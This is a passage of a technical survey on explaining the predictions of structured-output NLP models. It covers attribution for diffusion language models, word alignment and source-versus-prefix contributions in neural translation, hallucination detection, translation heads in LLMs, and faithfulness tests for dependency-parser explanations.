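SOInter, a method by Seyyedsalehi and colleagues that doesn't use paths, trains a neural network to select the *k* input features that matter most for one output variable, such as the head of one word. During training, it sets all the other features to zero and runs the original model on what is left. If the selection is good, the target variable should keep its value.

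The original model is a black box, so it supplies no gradient from which the selecting network could learn. SOInter therefore trains a second network, *E*, to imitate it. *E* takes an input and a complete output, and returns a low number, or energy, if the model would produce that output for that input. The selecting network then learns by minimising

$$\max\big\{0,\ E(\tilde{x}, [y_t, \tilde{y}_{-t}]) - E(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) + m\big\}$$

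Here $\tilde{x}$ is the reduced input, $\tilde{y}$ is the model's output for it, and *m* is a margin. In the first term, the target variable has its original value $y_t$, while the others have their new values $\tilde{y}_{-t}$. The penalty is therefore large when the original value no longer fits the rest of the output. If Casey's head depends on Kim's, the penalty pushes the network to keep the features that determine Kim's head as well.

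The resulting list of features does not show whether a feature acted on Casey's head directly or through Kim's. Seyyedsalehi and colleagues describe the output as a fixed number of variables, so a parser for sentences of any length would need an adapted version of SOInter. The explanation can only be as accurate as *E*'s imitation of the model, although SOInter keeps adjusting *E* as the selections change.

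Diffusion language models have no left-to-right order either. The common masked type starts with blanks and fills them in over a series of denoising steps. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapt integrated gradients to such models. Their method, DLIG, explains one step *t* and one layer $\ell$ at a time:

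$$\mathrm{DLIG}_t^{(\ell)} = (a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here *a* are the network's vectors at that layer, *a′* are the same vectors when the prompt is masked, and ⊙ means multiplying component by component. The target score $F_t$ is the log-probability of the tokens the model has written so far, or of a text the user supplies. The scores add up to the prompt's effect on $F_t$ at that step. Repeating the calculation over many steps and layers shows when and where each word mattered.

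Aswal and Hudelot tried DLIG on a small model they had trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered "yes" too often. For both "yes" and "no", the attribution centred just above layer 7 of 24, which is evidence against one possible explanation for the bias, that the model drew on the prompt at different layers for the two answers. In puzzles that required linking several facts, the support for correct answers was concentrated on the relevant facts, and was stronger for the last fact in the chain than for the first.

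DLIG keeps the partly written text the same in both runs, so it measures what the prompt contributes at a step given the text so far. It does not measure how a word filled in at step 10 influences another filled in at step 40. To test how much an early step mattered, Nguyen proposes disturbing that step, running the rest of the generation and measuring the change in the final output's log-probability. This takes more computation than DLIG, which Aswal and Hudelot present as a low-compute check to run before such experiments.

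### Should generated text receive attribution?

Researchers disagree about whether to attribute a generated word to the words the model generated before it. Some attribute only to the source. The latest words nearly always look relevant to the next one, if only because they determine which words would be grammatical, and they leave little attribution for the source that the user is asking about. Walker and Ewetz argue instead that ignoring the generated text makes an explanation incomplete, because it omits the steps through which the source had its effect. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* scores the earlier generated words, but it follows paths only through the layers of the network, so it does not trace those words back to the prompt.

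Nguyen treats the dispute, like the self-attribution fallacy, as a sign that people have not specified which question they are asking. The scores for "noire" show how far the answers can differ:

| Question | cow | black | La | vache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noire" next? | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Which English word accounts for "noire", given the French so far? | 0.1 | 0.4 | | |
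| Which English words led to "noire" by any route? | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |

The second row is the most useful for checking whether a translation is accurate. The third puts "cow" above "black", which is a reasonable account of the feminine ending but a poor guide to the word's meaning. In a similar case, Walker and Ewetz asked a model to list three facts from its prompt, and CAGE attributed the second and third items partly to the fact that the model had listed first. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. This helps explain how the model works, but it would distract a reader who only wants to find the source of the third item.

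In the pens example, the third question is the natural one to ask, because holding the reasoning fixed hides the influence of the "3" and the "4". It is also the natural question for a claim that an assistant built up over twenty turns.

The third question is also the hardest to check. A total that includes indirect influence should predict what the model would write if the source changed, for example if there were 2 boxes of pens instead of 3. But the removal tests for CAGE, FlashTrace and VTrace all rescore the original response, so they don't check whether the model would write "8" instead of "12". They show that these methods find input that supports the existing text, but not how well multiplying along paths predicts a new response.

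## How is a translation explained?

The oldest way to explain a translation is word alignment, which links each translated word to the source word it came from. When "The dog is black" is translated as "Le chien est noir", an alignment links "chien" to "dog" and "noir" to "black". Before neural networks, phrase-based systems modelled these links explicitly, so a developer could see which source words the system was translating at any moment. Neural translators don't have this step, so it is harder to tell which source words produced which target words, as *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2018) notes. Researchers have therefore tried to recover alignments from trained models. SOCRAT's groups of input and output words are a looser form of alignment.

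To judge a recovered alignment, researchers compare it with links that people have marked by hand. The annotators mark some links as sure (*S*) and others as merely possible. *P* contains both kinds. If *A* is the set of links that a method proposes, its alignment error rate is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

If each of the four words in "Le chien est noir" has one sure link, a method that proposes four links and gets three right has an alignment error rate of 1 − (3 + 3)/(4 + 4), or 25%.

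### What attention weights show

A dedicated neural translator has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. At each step *t*, the decoder takes in a mixture of vectors from the encoder:

$$z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector computed from source token *j*, and the attention weights $\alpha_{tj}$ add up to 1. These weights look like an alignment, so the usual method links each target word to the source token with the highest weight. This worked poorly with the Transformer, the network design behind most current translators and language models. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) reports an error rate of 53.4% on German–English.

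One reason is that the decoder computes the weights before it chooses the word. "Gestern ging er" could become "Yesterday he left" or "He left yesterday". "Yesterday" should align with "Gestern" and "He" with "er", but the attention weights at the first step are the same for both translations.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found another reason. In about 60% of a German–English Transformer's alignment errors, the highest weight fell on the final full stop or on the marker that ends the source sentence. The vectors $v_j$ for these tokens were close to zero, so if the end marker gets a weight of 0.9, $z_t$ is also close to zero. The decoder adds $z_t$ to a vector that carries information about the prefix, so the next word then depends mostly on the prefix. The pattern appeared in all five models they trained,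 although one used the full stop instead of the end marker. A high weight on the end marker is wrong as an alignment, but it shows that the model is using little of the source at that step.

Taking the size of the vectors into account reduces errors. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) measured how much each source vector contributed to the decoder's output in the fifth of six layers. Their method had an error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for attention weights, and the end marker's contribution almost disappeared.

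### Alignment from gradients

Ding and colleagues used gradient times input, with the probability of the target word as the target score. Unlike attention, this gives different scores for "Yesterday" and "He". They also tried a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the scores, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. These are their error rates for German–English:

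| Method | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
| Gradient times input | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

Without smoothing, the gradient is much worse than attention for the Transformer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer's output is so uneven that the slope at a single point is a poor guide to the surrounding region. In one example sentence, the link between "wir" and "we" scored very low without noise but ranked first with a moderate amount. With twice as much noise, the alignment was almost random. Applying the same smoothing to the attention weights did not help, so the improvement comes from the gradients and not just the noise. Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the test sentences, which slightly favours their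 Transformer results.

The sign of the scores also matters. The German sentence "wir glauben nicht, daß wir nur rosinen herauspicken sollten" has the reference translation "we do not believe that we should cherry-pick", which leaves out "nur" ("only"). A gradient method that ignored signs gave "nur" a high score for the word "should". When signs were kept, the score was strongly negative, which means that "nur" counted against "should" and the two words should not be linked.

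In these tests, the models scored human translations, including words they might never have produced. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the models' own translations. The Transformer's error rate was 50.2% with attention and 26.6% with smoothed gradients. However, the reference links came from an automatic aligner because nobody had annotated these translations by hand.

### Correct alignments that explain little

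The best aligner in Ding and colleagues' comparison was GIZA++, with an error rate of 21.0%. GIZA++ is a separate statistical program that learns from pairs of sentences without using the translation model. Its alignments therefore can't be evidence of how the model works, however accurate they are, so the alignment error rate measures an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

A faithful explanation may also include links that no annotator would draw. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked at a German speech whose translation contains "ladies and gentlemen". They added noise to the source embeddings but not the prefix, and measured how much each word's probability varied. Then they did the reverse. The prefix contributed heavily to the prediction of "gentlemen", and gradients showed that "ladies" was an important part of the prefix. In "thanking Mr Burtone for his report", "for"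 depended strongly on "thanking". An alignment covers only source words, so it misses the influence of the prefix. It would also miss the link from "cow" to the feminine ending of "noire".

Lowering the error rate can make the explanation worse. Some methods read the attention weights one step later, when the decoder takes the word it has just produced as input. This lowers the error rate because the word is now known, so its counterpart in the source is easier to find. But the decoder is by then choosing the next word, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that these weights are less informative about what influenced the model's output. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to compare gradient methods, because the correct links are often ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clear answer, such as subject–verb agreement.

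### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) measures how much of each prediction comes from the source and how much from the prefix. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended it to Transformer translators. It starts with the logit of the most probable next token and passes this amount, the relevance, backwards through the network. Each unit *j* divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units *i* that feed into it:

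$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit *i* adds to unit *j*. (The formula leaves out a constant term that some units have.) If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its inputs are 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Attention and a few other operations need an approximation based on gradients.

The amounts that a unit passes on always add up to what it received. This is the conservation rule. In a translator, some relevance crosses from the decoder to the encoder at each decoder layer and continues back to the source words, while the rest ends up on the prefix. If the total is set to 1, then at every step

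$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

The first sum is the source share and the second is the prefix share. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is 1.

Completeness also fixes a total, but integrated gradients can give one word +1.5 and another −0.5, which can't be read as shares. LRP avoids this by ignoring negative contributions, so it cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. Voita and colleagues also tried a version that counted positive and negative contributions equally, but rejected it because the resulting maps did not look reasonable, so the shares depend on a judgement of plausibility.

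They applied the method to English–French models and averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the end marker. This makes sense because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words remain to be translated and places more demands on fluency.

The source share also depended on the type of prefix. It was higher when the prefix came from the model's own translation than when it came from a human translation, perhaps because the model produces simpler sentences. When the prefix came from an unrelated sentence, the source share fell at every position, even if the prefix was only one token long, and the model tended to continue the unrelated text.

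Voita and colleagues suspected that training was partly responsible. During ordinary training, a translation model continues only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. They compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations the model generates. When given unrelated prefixes, the model trained this way had the highest source share of those they tested. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during ordinary training also raised the source share.

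Models trained on more data, from 1 million up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words at each step. The change during training was less regular:

1. At first, the source share fell and the model concentrated on fewer words. Most of the change happened here.
2. The source share then rose, and the model drew on more words.
3. The source share fell again, very slowly, as the model settled.

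With 20 million sentence pairs there was a fourth and slower stage, in which the model again concentrated on fewer words.

### Detecting hallucinated translations

In translation, a hallucination is output that has partly or entirely lost its connection to the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a marvellous view translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". If a model makes little use of the source when it hallucinates, a low source share should reveal the hallucination.

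The first evidence came from hallucinations that Ferrando and colleagues provoked by inserting an "unknown word" token into the prefix. They kept the cases where a good translation turned into an unrelated one, and the source share was much lower in these cases. They measured the share with ALTI+, which scores contributions in the same way as FlashTrace and multiplies the scores along the paths through the layers. ALTI+ stops before the softmax, so, like attention, it cannot give separate explanations for two words that the model might write at the same step.

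Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+ on naturally occurring hallucinations. They used 3,415 German–English translations that earlier detectors had flagged as suspicious, 323 of which professional annotators had labelled as hallucinations. In the table, AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing would score 50%. Precision is the proportion of translations the measure flags that are hallucinations, when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

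| Measure | AUC, all | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the translation | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |

The source share worked very well for fully detached hallucinations, where nothing in the output came from the source. For hallucinations in general, it was hardly useful at this threshold, since flagging every translation would already give a precision of about 9.5%. Dale and colleagues think the averaging may be the cause, because a translation that is half correct can still have a normal average. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of the two sentences, did better overall without using the translation model's internals.

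Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, reached a different conclusion about the source share. They compared three hypotheses about a hallucinating model:

- It relies too little on the source as a whole.
- It relies on a small part of the source.
- It relies on the same parts of the source at every step.

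To test these hypotheses, Xu and colleagues made small changes to English sentences, such as spelling mistakes, and looked for cases where the Chinese translation became unrelated. With a few letters missing, a sentence about Republicans abroad not running an election was translated as one about administrators' right to delete comments. Using LRP, they found that the source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations, which contradicts the first hypothesis. The other two held. When hallucinating, the model drew on fewer source words, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and kept drawing on the same ones.

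They measured this last pattern, which they call staticity, with the cosine similarity between the source scores of neighbouring parts of the translation. Suppose a source has two words. If their scores are (0.9, 0.1) for one part of the translation and (0.1, 0.9) for the next, the similarity is 0.22, because the high score has moved from the first word to the second. If the scores stay at (0.9, 0.1), the similarity is 1.

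Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on unprovoked hallucinations in two language pairs. The figures are AUC scores.

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source patterns from LRP | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| The same patterns from attention weights | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality | 82.4% | 89.4% |
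| LASER, a sentence-similarity model | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| XLM-R, a large language model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6% | 93.3% |

Removing staticity lowered the AUC to 76.6% and 80.0%, whereas removing the other features barely changed it. These test sets contained far more hallucinations than ordinary output. In a more realistic trial with 10,000 news sentences, nine of the 20 translations that the LRP classifier ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations. Keeping only the translations that both this classifier and LASER flagged gave a precision of 89%, but there were just nine of them.

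The studies may disagree about the source share because their hallucinations arose in different ways. Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the prefix, which may lead a model to continue the prefix, whereas Xu and colleagues disturbed the source, which may lead a model to focus on a few source words. Unprovoked hallucinations could be of either kind. The studies also used different methods, with Dale and colleagues choosing ALTI+ over LRP because it takes less computation. A low source share therefore seems to be a good warning sign of one severe type of hallucination, but a normal share does not guarantee that a translation is sound.

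The source share can also help repair a translation. Dale and colleagues had the model produce ten alternatives for each of 200 sentences, most of which it had originally mistranslated, and kept the alternative with the highest source share. Annotators judged 49% of the chosen translations correct, compared with 20% of the originals. When LaBSE was used to choose instead, 56% were correct. All the selection methods they evaluated manually cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

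### Do these findings hold for large language models?

Most large language models have no separate encoder, and their attention weights are even harder to read as an alignment. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged these weights over all 32 layers of a translator built on Llama 2. For "Heute gehe ich in den Park", every piece of the English translation tended to attend to the same German word, "in".

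Individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights, can give better word alignments. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a simultaneous speech translation system that uses eight heads of a Gemma model for each language pair. Its developers chose the heads that best reproduced word alignments supplied by GPT-5-mini. Even so, 81% of the attention fell on parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, so the system uses only the weights on the source words. This makes alignment usable again, but it requires alignments from another source to select the heads.

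*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama 2 and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation. The prompts contained five example translations, so ALTI had to divide credit for each prediction among the examples, the source sentence and the prefix. As in earlier work, the source contributed more when the model translated into English than out of it.

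The examples also had a large influence. In over 95% of cases, models not trained on parallel texts (sentences paired with their translations) relied more on the first example than on any other. Position alone does not explain this, because an instruction placed before the examples contributed very little. Training on parallel texts reduced the influence of the examples, but further training on single-language text did not.

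Zaranis and colleagues also found hallucinations to which the source contributed little. In one, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word, and the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. This fits the earlier work on dedicated translators, but the evidence is individual cases, not a measured detection rate. Because a language model can draw on examples in the prompt as well as on the source and the prefix, a detector has to consider the whole prompt.

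### Which components do the translating?

Other researchers look for the parts of a language model that make translation possible. Their explanations are global, so they don't show why a model wrote "noire" in a particular sentence.

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 2 translates single words. They gave the model prompts such as "English: cloud - 中文:", where the last word means "Chinese", and matching prompts in which "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the "Nothing" run into the original run and measured the change in the correct word's logit. Fewer than 5% of the attention heads had a noticeable effect. Some of these attended to the source word, some to signals such as the language name or the colon, and some to neighbouring tokens.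 When the model translated the German or Russian word for "book" into Chinese, the representations in its middle layers were closest to the English word, which suggests that English served as an intermediate step.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended this approach to whole sentences and to newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They gave the model five example translations and then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. Either the translations were in the wrong languages, or they were in the right language but unrelated to the source. For each head *l*, they replaced its output on the spoiled prompt $\tilde{c}$ with its average output $\bar{a}_l$ on intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the correct next token *y*:

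$$\Delta_l = \log p(y \mid \tilde{c},\, a_l \leftarrow \bar{a}_l) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c})$$

A translation has many tokens, so they measured this at the position where the predictions from the intact and spoiled prompts differed most. Measuring it at the first token instead generally identified similar heads.

Fewer than 1% of the attention heads stood out, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. One group responded to the choice of language and another to the meaning, with little overlap. To check that these heads cause the model to translate, Lasnier and colleagues added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group while the model read a sentence without any instruction. The model translated about as well as it did with an instruction. Switching off 1% of the language heads made the model unable to write in the target language when translating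 from English. With the meaning heads off, the model still wrote in English when translating into English, but it translated badly. Switching off random heads did not have these effects.

The two studies agree only in part. Lasnier and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama 2 and classified four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads for English–Chinese as language heads. But Zhang and colleagues' top-ranked head had almost no effect in the new test. The test also did not pick out the heads that another team had identified in a Qwen model as aligning each translated word with its source. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two searches, since switching off those alignment heads also harms translation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already described a head that aligned words across languages, by attending to the matching word, but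 did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation.

It is also unclear how specific these heads are to translation, and some may play a more general role in processing language. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found heads that mattered across 56 translation directions in two models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Switching off the ten that helped translation most also weakened the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested.

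## How is a parse explained?

A graph-based dependency parser scores every possible link, or arc, between a word and a head, and returns the tree with the highest total score. One can therefore explain a single link or the whole tree. A single link is easier to explain, but its score alone may not show why it is in the tree.

### When two words choose each other

McDonald, Pereira and colleagues, in *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms* (2005), illustrate the procedure with the sentence "John saw Mary". These are their scores, divided by ten to make the probabilities below easier to read:

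| Word | Head: root | Head: John | Head: saw | Head: Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.9 | – | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| saw | 1.0 | 2.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Mary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | – |

If every word takes its best-scoring head, "John" depends on "saw" and "saw" depends on "John", which is a loop. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, a standard way to find the best tree, treats the two words as one unit and compares the ways of attaching that unit to the rest:

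- If "saw" depends on the root, "John" can keep "saw" as its head, for a total of 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0.
- If "John" depends on the root, "saw" can keep "John", for a total of 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9.
- Attaching the unit to "Mary" gives 3.1 at best.

The first option wins. "Mary" depends on "saw", and the whole tree scores 7.0.

"Saw" is assigned its second-best head because giving "John" its second-best legal head would have lowered the total score more. If John's score for the root were 2.1 instead of 0.9, the best tree would make "John" the root word and "saw" its dependent, for a total of 7.1. Like Casey in the earlier example, "saw" would then have a different head although none of its own scores had changed.

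### Three targets for an explanation

The simplest target score is the link's score $s_{ij}$, where *j* is the head of word *i*. A common variant applies a softmax to the scores of all the candidate heads of word *i*, which gives the probability that *j* is the head. Neither score reflects the constraint that the parse must be a tree.

The second target is the link's marginal probability, which does. It requires a probability for every tree *y*, and the marginal is the sum over the trees that contain the link:

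$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp \sum_{(i,j) \in y} s_{ij}}{\sum_{y'} \exp \sum_{(i,j) \in y'} s_{ij}} \qquad\quad p_{ij} = \sum_{y \,\ni\, (i,j)} p(y \mid x)$$

A program can compute this without listing the trees, because the determinant of a matrix built from the scores gives the sum in the denominator. The third target is the score of the whole tree, either as a plain total or as the log-probability $\log p(y \mid x)$.

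Raising John's score for the root has very different effects on the targets for the link that makes "saw" depend on the root. The probabilities cover the nine trees with a single root word.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the link | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability among the heads of "saw" | 24% | 24% |
| Marginal probability of the link | 73% | 49% |
| Total score of the original tree | 7.0 | 7.0 |
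| Probability of the original tree | 60% | 40% |

Before the change, the softmax over the heads of "saw" gives "John" 67%, but the parser chooses the root. An attribution for the root's softmax probability would explain why that link is unlikely, when the user wants to know why the parser chose it. The marginal probability is highest for the root, which matches the parser's choice, and it changes with John's scores.

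Marginals also have a weakness, because they depend on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the choice of tree. With the original scores, which are ten times as large, the winning tree has a probability of over 99.99%. McDonald and colleagues trained their parser to score the correct tree above the others by a margin, not to produce probabilities, so the marginals for such a parser depend partly on choices made by the person explaining it.

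Explaining a whole-tree score covers the entire parse rather than a single link. The plain total has the same fault as a logit, since adding 2 to every link's score adds 6 to every three-word tree without affecting the choice between them. The tree's log-probability avoids this. Its gradient with respect to a link's score is $1 - p_{ij}$ if the link is in the tree and $-p_{ij}$ if it isn't, so the explanation gives the most weight to uncertain links. In the example, the gradient is 0.34 for John's link to "saw" but only 0.12 for Mary's. A user who asked about Mary's link would learn little from this explanation.

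A contrast between two trees can be more informative. The best tree in which "saw" does not depend on the root scores 5.9, or 1.1 less than the winner. The two trees differ in only two links, so the gap splits into two parts:

$$7.0 - 5.9 = \underbrace{(1.0 - 2.0)}_{\text{saw}} + \underbrace{(3.0 - 0.9)}_{\text{John}} = -1.0 + 2.1$$

The scores of "saw" lower the link's total score, but those of "John" raise it by more. One could then attribute each part to the words of the sentence.

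### How often does the tree constraint matter?

If the best-scoring heads for each word form a tree, that tree is the highest-scoring one, and the tree constraint changes nothing. In *Dependency Parsing as Head Selection*, Zhang, Cheng and Lapata (2016) trained a parser to choose each word's head independently. On held-out development data, its choices formed trees for 95% of English sentences and 87% of Chinese ones. They ran the spanning-tree algorithm only on the rest.

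In *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018) did a similar experiment on a different kind of parse. A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. Their parser scores every label for every span of words, with a score of zero for "not a phrase", and then finds the highest-scoring tree. They also trained a variant that picks the best label for each span independently, so two of its phrases could overlap without one containing the other. The variant's F-measure was 92.20, against 92.22 for the original, and its phrases formed a valid tree for 94.5% of sentences.

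This helps anyone who wants to explain a parse part by part. A user can check whether each word's head in the tree is also its best-scoring head. If so, the word's own scores are enough to explain the choice; otherwise, the explanation has to include other words' scores. The evidence from constituency parsing is less direct because the variant was a newly trained model, and a similar average score doesn't show that the original parser's constraint had no effect on the same sentences. The remaining 5% or so may also be the difficult sentences that a developer most wants explained.

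Even when decoding changes nothing, the parts of a parse depend on one another. Gaddy and colleagues froze their parser's network and trained a small classifier to predict, from a span's vector, the label of the phrase containing that span. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time, while guessing from the span's own label would be right at most 43.3% of the time. The network had apparently encoded much of the surrounding structure before it scored any labels. An attribution for one phrase can show which words influenced that phrase, but not whether they did so through the network's representation of a larger one.

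### Which words affect a link's score?

Falenska and Kuhn (2019), in *The (Non-)Utility of Structural Features in BiLSTM-based Dependency Parsers*, found something similar by applying gradients to the scores of individual links. Their parser passes the sentence through a BiLSTM, a network that reads it in both directions, and scores each link from just two vectors, one for the head and one for the dependent. For each word *k*, with input vector $x_k$, they computed its share of the total gradient:

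$$\text{impact}(k) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \partial s_{ij} / \partial x_k \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert \partial s_{ij} / \partial x_m \rVert}$$

They then averaged the results by each word's place in the predicted tree. The head and the dependent had by far the most impact. The group with the next most impact included the dependent's own dependents and its siblings (the other words with the same head). This group had more impact than unrelated words two positions away from the head or the dependent.

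To check that this information mattered, Falenska and Kuhn trained new parsers in which the BiLSTM could not see one word in a given position. Hiding a sibling reduced accuracy most, followed by hiding a dependent of the dependent and the head's own head. They caution that hiding a word also distorts the distances between the others, but a further comparison supports their conclusion. Giving the parser explicit information about siblings raised accuracy by 0.81 points without the BiLSTM, but by an insignificant 0.07 with it. The BiLSTM therefore seems to supply that information already.

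The impact measure is a gradient norm, so it can't show whether a sibling supported a link or counted against it. The averages describe the parser's general behaviour, so they also can't show whether an explanation of a particular link is faithful.

### Testing explanations on prepositional phrases

Yin and colleagues tested that directly. They named two obstacles: a structured output has no single score to explain, and removing words changes both the prediction and the correct answer more than it does in classification.

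Yin and colleagues avoided the first obstacle by explaining one ambiguous decision per sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the phrase "with a telescope" can describe the seeing or the cat, so the head of "with" is either "saw" or "cat". Here it is probably "saw", but it would be "cat" if the sentence ended in "a tail". They call the last noun the disambiguating noun. Such decisions are hard for parsers. *Ontology-Aware Token Embeddings for Prepositional Phrase Attachment* (2017) reports that a competitive English parser got 88.5% of ambiguous prepositional phrases right, compared with 94.2% of all heads.

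Yin and colleagues took 100 such sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English text. They used Dozat and Manning's DeepBiaffine parser with a simplified one-layer BiLSTM. The target score was the log-probability of the preposition's head among all its candidate heads. Since "saw" and "cat" are usually the only serious candidates, this score mostly reflects the gap between them, much as a contrastive score would. The score ignores the tree constraint, but that matters little here because "with" can depend on either word without creating a loop. The results therefore provide little evidence about links like the one between "saw" and the root in "John saw Mary".

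They used two tests. Comprehensiveness removes the top 10, 20 and 30% of words and measures the drop in the score. They left out sufficiency because keeping only a few words of a sentence makes no sense for a parser. The other test, sensitivity, leaves every word in place and looks for the smallest change to the embeddings of the highlighted words *r* that alters the prediction:

$$\epsilon_r = \min \lVert \delta_r \rVert_F \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta_r) \neq f(e(x))$$

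Here $\delta_r$ is the change, and the double bars denote its overall size. If the highlighted words matter, a small change to them should be enough, so lower is better. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so Yin and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the embeddings in the direction that most reduces the score while keeping the total change within a limit. A binary search then finds the smallest limit that works.

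| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.195 | 4.529 |
| Occlusion | 0.194 | 4.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.190 | 4.315 |
| PGD times input | 0.163 | 4.704 |
| PGD norm | 0.157 | 3.358 |
| Gradient norm | 0.156 | 3.373 |
| Certify | 0.155 | 4.701 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.153 | 5.252 |
| Gradient times input | 0.152 | 5.257 |
| Random scores | 0.051 | 10.928 |

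DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Yin and colleagues devised the two PGD methods and Certify. The PGD methods run a short attack on the whole sentence and score each word by how its embedding moved, while Certify uses a guaranteed lower bound on the score near the input.

Every method did much better than random scores on both tests, which is the firmest result. The ranking of the methods depends on the test. LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients did best on the removal test, which removes words, and the two norm-based methods did best on the sensitivity test, which changes embeddings slightly. The sensitivity test probably favours the PGD norm because the two work in much the same way, just as removal tests probably favour LIME and occlusion. The plain gradient norm did almost as well on sensitivity with far less computation. With only 100 sentences,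 the difference between 0.194 and 0.195 is too small to be meaningful.

### How much did the tests disturb the tree?

Yin and colleagues also measured how similar the parser's whole output was before and after each test, using the words highlighted by four of the methods. The similarity was between 0.79 and 0.82 when they removed words, and 0.95 or 0.96 when they changed embeddings. They conclude that sensitivity suits parsing better, because a drop in the score is hard to interpret if the rest of the tree has changed too.

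The difference comes partly from the tests' design. The sensitivity test stops at the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas the removal test takes out up to 30% of the words, even if removing fewer would alter it. Sentences in the treebank average 23.5 words. If similarity is the share of links that stay the same, changing just one link in a sentence of that length lowers it to 0.96, so the sensitivity test altered little beyond the link in question. Removal altered about five links, even though Yin and colleagues kept each word's part-of-speech tag in place. The parser still received, for example, a noun tag where a noun was missing.

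Slightly changing a word's embedding produces a vector that may not correspond to any word. The test therefore shows how close the parser is to another decision, but not which real sentence would lead to it. Replacing "telescope" with "tail" would keep the sentence natural and its structure nearly the same, but it would also change the correct head.

### Is the disambiguating noun the right answer?

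Yin and colleagues propose using the disambiguating noun as a proxy for the ground truth because, they argue, a parser must rely on it. They counted how often each method ranked this noun near the top. The gradient norm and the PGD norm tended to do so, which they describe as consistent with human judgement. The important words were generally the preposition, the verb or noun before it, and the disambiguating noun.

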